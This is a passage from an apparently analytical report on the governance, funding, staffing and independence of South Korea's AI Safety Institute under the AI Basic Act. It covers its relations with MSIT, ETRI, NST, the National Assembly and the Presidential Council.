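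ITIF is right that compute is a crude measure. A smaller model may be more dangerous than a larger one, and because a system has to meet all the decree's criteria, the duty does not apply to a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. But compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A test based on a model's abilities would fit the risk better, but someone would have to examine the model first to know whether the law applied. If the institute did this, it would need more staff and a right of access, and ITIF's amendment to Article 12 provides neither.

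A right of access would be the larger change. Lawmakers introduced further bills to amend the Act in 2026, and MSIT set up a study group on revising it, but the institute still had no enforcement powers when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey on 30 July. The case for compulsory access is that companies are most likely to refuse a voluntary safety test when it is most needed. The case against it is that companies now talk to the institute partly because it cannot punish them, and that the institute is small and might lack the staff to use the right. Foreign developers might also delay releases in Korea rather than hand over their newest models.

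A more limited reform would keep the power with the minister. He can already demand data under Article 40 when he suspects a violation, and the reform would let him also require a test by the institute in such cases. Ordinary cooperation would stay voluntary, but the institute would become part of enforcement, which its director has said it is not.

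## Who directs, funds and supervises the institute

Article 12 lets the Minister of Science and ICT operate the AI Safety Institute, but the institute's staff belong to ETRI, which has its own president and a research council above it. The National Assembly votes the money, and the Presidential Council sets AI policy for every ministry. These were the main office-holders in late 2026, with the month of the latest report that shows each of them in the post:

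| Post | Holder | In office as of |
|---|---|---|
| Minister of Science and ICT, also deputy prime minister | Bae Kyung-hoon | November 2026 |
| Second vice minister, MSIT | Ryu Je-myung | June 2026 |
| Head of MSIT's AI policy office | Kim Kyeong-man | January 2026 |
| Director of the AI Safety Institute | Kim Myung-joo | November 2026 |
| President of ETRI | Park Se-woong | September 2026 |
| Chair of the research council above ETRI | Kim Young-sik | May 2026 |
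| Standing vice chair of the Presidential Council | Ha Jung-woo | November 2026 |

### The ministry and the institute's tasks

The Act lists the institute's tasks in general terms, which leaves MSIT a lot of say in what the institute does. In his interview with Kim Dong-won on 19 November 2026, Kim Myung-joo said the institute's achievements included its safety evaluation for the "independent AI foundation model" project, through which MSIT helps Korean companies build their own large models. A week before the interview, MSIT and the institute launched a group of 80 people who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies concerned.

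Some of the institute's work comes from outside the ministry. It helped evaluate AI that Kakao and the National Assembly were about to deploy, and studied the safety of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) with a research body in Singapore.

Within MSIT, the AI policy office is responsible for the Act. Its head, Kim Kyeong-man, presented the law to reporters two days before it took effect, and Asia News Network quotes him as saying the goal was "not to stop AI development through regulation". The second vice minister ranks above him and oversees the half of the ministry that covers AI and telecommunications. Ryu Je-myung held that post when he attended the opening of the AI Policy Center in June, according to *인공지능정책센터 출범* (Kang Seong-jeon, 2026).

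### ETRI and the council above it

ETRI operates under a separate law on state-funded research institutes in science and technology. Article 4 of that law makes each of these institutes a legal person, so ETRI, unlike the AI Safety Institute, can hire people, own buildings and sign contracts in its own name. Article 10 guarantees the research institutes "autonomous management", according to the law's English contents list.

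Because the institute has no legal personality, a binding contract, for example to rent computing power or employ a researcher, would have to be in ETRI's name. This matters little for a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not binding. The institute signed one with OpenAI in June 2026. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화*, reports that the signing took place at ETRI's Seoul office and that the memorandum built on an October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and MSIT.

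Park Se-woong, an electrical engineer from Seoul National University, became ETRI's eleventh president on 20 May 2026, Digital Today reported. The board of the National Research Council of Science & Technology (NST) had approved him the day before for a term ending on 19 May 2029. The Asia Business Daily reported the appointment in *NST Appoints Seung Park and Seokmin Shin as Heads of ETRI* (2026), whose headline gets his name wrong.

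ETRI does not seem to have its own board. The law's chapter on research institutes provides for a president, while the article on a board of directors is in the chapter on the research council. NST's board therefore does some of what a company's board would do, both for ETRI and for other institutes, 23 in all according to NST's 2024 advertisement for a new chair.

The minister also has some influence over NST. According to the job description for NST's chair, a committee of NST board members and institute heads recommends candidates, the Minister of Science and ICT proposes one of them, and the President appoints the chair. The chair presides over the board that chooses ETRI's president.

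It is less clear who makes the final choice of the institute's director. Article 12 does not mention the post. In 2024 The Asia Business Daily described ETRI's president as leading the search, but MSIT announced Kim Myung-joo's appointment. Kim's term ends in November 2027, well before Park Se-woong's, so Park will still be at ETRI when someone has to choose a successor.

### Where the lines cross

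If the minister wants the institute to double its number of evaluators, he can make this a priority under Article 12 and ask for the money in the budget. But ETRI has to create the posts, advertise them and pay the salaries under its own rules. If ETRI's president wants to move two good engineers from the institute to a laboratory that builds language models, the minister would have to object through his general influence over ETRI, because Article 12 sets no minimum number of staff.

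ETRI depends on state funding, and MSIT writes rules for how the research institutes operate. In January 2024 the government took NST's institutes off its list of public institutions, which freed them from limits on staffing and personnel costs that had applied for 16 years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *22 Science and Technology Research Institutes Deregistered as Public Institutions* (2024). The following year MSIT issued its own operating regulations. *Research Institutes Hire World-Renowned Scholars as 'National Special Research Fellows'*, in the same newspaper, reports that the regulations allow special recruitment of leading researchers. ETRI gained more freedom to compete for talent, but under rules that MSIT controls.

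ETRI therefore manages its daily work independently but has fairly little autonomy in a dispute over policy. A minister who cared about the institute could probably prevail in such a dispute. The institute is at greater risk if the minister loses interest, because ETRI has plenty of other work for its staff.

### Staff and budget

The institute was eventually supposed to have about 30 people, but a current total is harder to find. Kim Dong-won reported in an earlier ZDNet Korea article that it had only six safety evaluators. Their section also classifies risks and builds testing infrastructure, according to the institute's *Organization* page.

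Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that in October 2025 Kim Myung-joo expected "sharply increased funding in 2026". Kim planned to spend it on more testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company.

For 2027 there is a broader set of figures. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Science and ICT Committee, obtained them from MSIT, and Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, published them on 6 October. They come from the government's budget proposal:

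| Category | 2027 proposal | Change from 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance and infrastructure | 6,149 billion won | +116% | model development, computing, data |
| AI safety and trust | 27.4 billion won | +36% | safety evaluation and verification, red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), work against deepfakes, ethics and impact assessment |

The two categories make up 65.2% and 0.3% of a total of 9.43 trillion won, leaving about 3.25 trillion won in neither. The article calls this total the ministry's budget, but it is presumably only the part for AI, since MSIT's whole budget was already 18.9 trillion won in 2025.

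The safety figure covers the whole ministry, not just the institute. An increase of 36% implies MSIT had about 20 billion won for safety and trust in 2026. If the institute's entire 2026 budget of 8.9 billion won counts towards that total, it received slightly less than half.

Lee's main comparison is the 224 to 1 ratio between the two categories. In 2024, the first year with any money for safety and trust, the ratio was 36 to 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since chips cost far more than evaluators and even a government that took safety very seriously would spend more on computing. One project to buy servers with graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Without it, the ratio would be about 84 to 1, still more than twice the 2024 ratio.

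The comparison also treats computing and safety as separate needs, although the institute needs computing power too. Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won that testing an agent means watching it complete a whole task in a simulated environment. To assess how well an agent can hack, for instance, evaluators must see whether it can find a weakness, get into a system and reach its target. These runs are long and evaluators must repeat them, so the cost of testing is rising. If MSIT gave the institute a small share of the new servers, that might help more than a modest budget increase.

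### Audits and the National Assembly

The institute's finances are subject to the same checks as the rest of ETRI's. ETRI has an audit and inspection department, and the law on research institutes provides for internal and external audits, yearly accounts and evaluations of each institute. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, can also examine bodies that receive public money.

These checks concern money and management. An auditor can find out whether the institute paid too much for a server, but is unlikely to notice that its test for dangerous biological knowledge was too easy. Outside researchers could notice that if the institute publishes its methods and results.

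The Science and ICT Committee supervises the ministry that supervises the institute. It can question the minister and demand documents, and it reviews any bill that would change Article 12, but it cannot tell the director what to test. Committee members can request information, as Lee did with the budget figures. She belongs to the president's party, so the complaint about safety spending did not come only from the opposition.

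### The Presidential Council

The Presidential Council can influence the institute through MSIT, but has no direct authority over it. The President chairs the Council, and Ha Jung-woo, once a candidate to direct the institute, leads the Council's work as standing vice chair. Article 8 of the AI Basic Act lets the Council deliberate and decide on national AI policy and make recommendations to ministries.

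In February 2026 the Council and MSIT published the Korea AI Action Plan, which is also the national AI plan for 2026 to 2028. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, most of them with a deadline in 2026. MSIT is responsible for 121 of the recommendations, almost four times as many as any other ministry. Since it published the plan jointly, MSIT presumably had some influence over the recommendations it was given. Item 34 concerns the revision of the AI Basic Act.

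Some of the plan's recommendations assign work in the institute's field to other agencies. The National Intelligence Service is to set up red-teaming for public-sector AI by mid-2027. It is also to prepare for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI, although the institute counts AI's help with chemical and biological weapons among the main dangers. The plan lists MSIT and other agencies as partners in both projects, but not the institute, though MSIT could still involve it.

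On 6 November 2026 the Council adopted a framework for AI legislation. Legislators and the government had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in the 29 months since the current Assembly opened, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, sets out its four principles:

- amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones
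- consider a separate law for defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act does not cover
- clarify companies' existing obligations in preference to adding new ones
- legislate quickly if misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, health or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with

The framework gives the institute no new role, but it could affect Kim Myung-joo's top priority, access to models before their release. He told Kim Dong-won that companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that Korea should secure access through diplomacy and changes to its rules. A right of access would fit the first principle, since the Assembly could add it to the AI Basic Act, but it would conflict with the third because it would put a new obligation on companies. The fourth allows exceptions only when a danger has become real, and testing before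 release is meant to find dangers earlier.

*기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (Park Jong-jin, 2026) describes the framework as something to consult before legislating. The Council will check whether ministries follow it, but members of the Assembly, who introduce most bills, can ignore it.

The institute has some influence on the Council in return. Its *AI Safety Policy* page mentions work with the safety and trust subcommittee of the National AI Committee, the Council's former name. The Council is setting up a task force on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The task force is to propose ten additions to the Action Plan by June 2027, which would be an obvious opportunity to give the institute a larger role.

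### The dispute over independence

The civic groups object to MSIT enforcing the Act because it also promotes the industry, and the same objection applies to the institute. MSIT pays for Korean companies to develop large models, and the institute it operates evaluates those models for safety. If a model did badly, the ministry would have a reason to want the result played down.

The top officials also come from the AI industry. Bae Kyung-hoon led LG AI Research before he became minister in 2025, and Ha Jung-woo led AI innovation at Naver Cloud. LG AI Research and Naver were two of the institute's first partners. These ties give the institute's critics another reason to want it to be more independent of the ministry. They are not evidence that either man favours his old employer, and a government that wants ministers who understand AI will often find them in companies.

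ETRI has a conflict of its own, because it builds AI. In September 2026 Park Se-woong announced that ETRI would rely less on government-commissioned research and concentrate on national missions centred on AI and digital transformation (Song Yoon-seop, 2026, *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "AI 기반 국가임무 중심 연구기관으로 대전환"*). By November ETRI had drawn up six main roles for itself. The first is to develop core AI technology that everyone can trust and use (Kim Young-jun, 2026, *AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립*). The institute fits that goal because trust is part of it, but it has to compete for staff against laboratories whose job is to make AI more capable.

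The AI Basic Act's article on the AI Safety Institute does not protect the institute's independence. By contrast, the government's Action Plan directs MSIT to found a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026 to develop advanced AI, under a plan that should include guaranteed independence, top researchers and any necessary legislation.

Placing the institute inside ETRI also has advantages. ETRI's staff and facilities let the institute open quickly, and they still save it money. An independent agency of about 30 people would need its own personnel department, accountants and computer security, leaving fewer evaluators on the same budget. ETRI's legal autonomy also puts some distance between the minister and the researchers, since he is not their employer. However, Article 10 of the law on research institutes, which protects ETRI's management from outsiders, does not protect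 a unit of ETRI from that management.

Korea's arrangement is not unusual. Britain's institute is part of the government department that promotes the British AI industry, and it has still built a strong reputation. A safety institute close to a ministry can get its findings to people who can act on them. This matters for the Korean institute because, as Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won, it provides evidence that companies and the government then use to make decisions. But because evidence is all it has to offer, its credibility also matters more.

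In his account of the first two years, Kim seems more worried about access and capacity than about interference. He has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their models without the risk of an accident spreading to other systems. He wants specialist companies to take over some of the evaluations, because the institute cannot do them all, and he wants foreign governments to recognise Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat the tests. The institute could do all of this from inside ETRI, as well as open the website it plans for early 2027, where people can report harm from AI and find out which agency can help.

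Kim's account deserves some caution, since a director who depends on MSIT and ETRI for money and staff is unlikely to criticize them in an interview. But critics of the present arrangement base their case on incentives and have not pointed to a result that the ministry or ETRI suppressed. Independence alone would not solve the problems Kim describes, because an independent institute without a right of access would still have to ask companies for their models. The June 2026 decision to start publishing results is probably a better safeguard than independence for now, and it will matter most if a model that MSIT has paid for fails a test.
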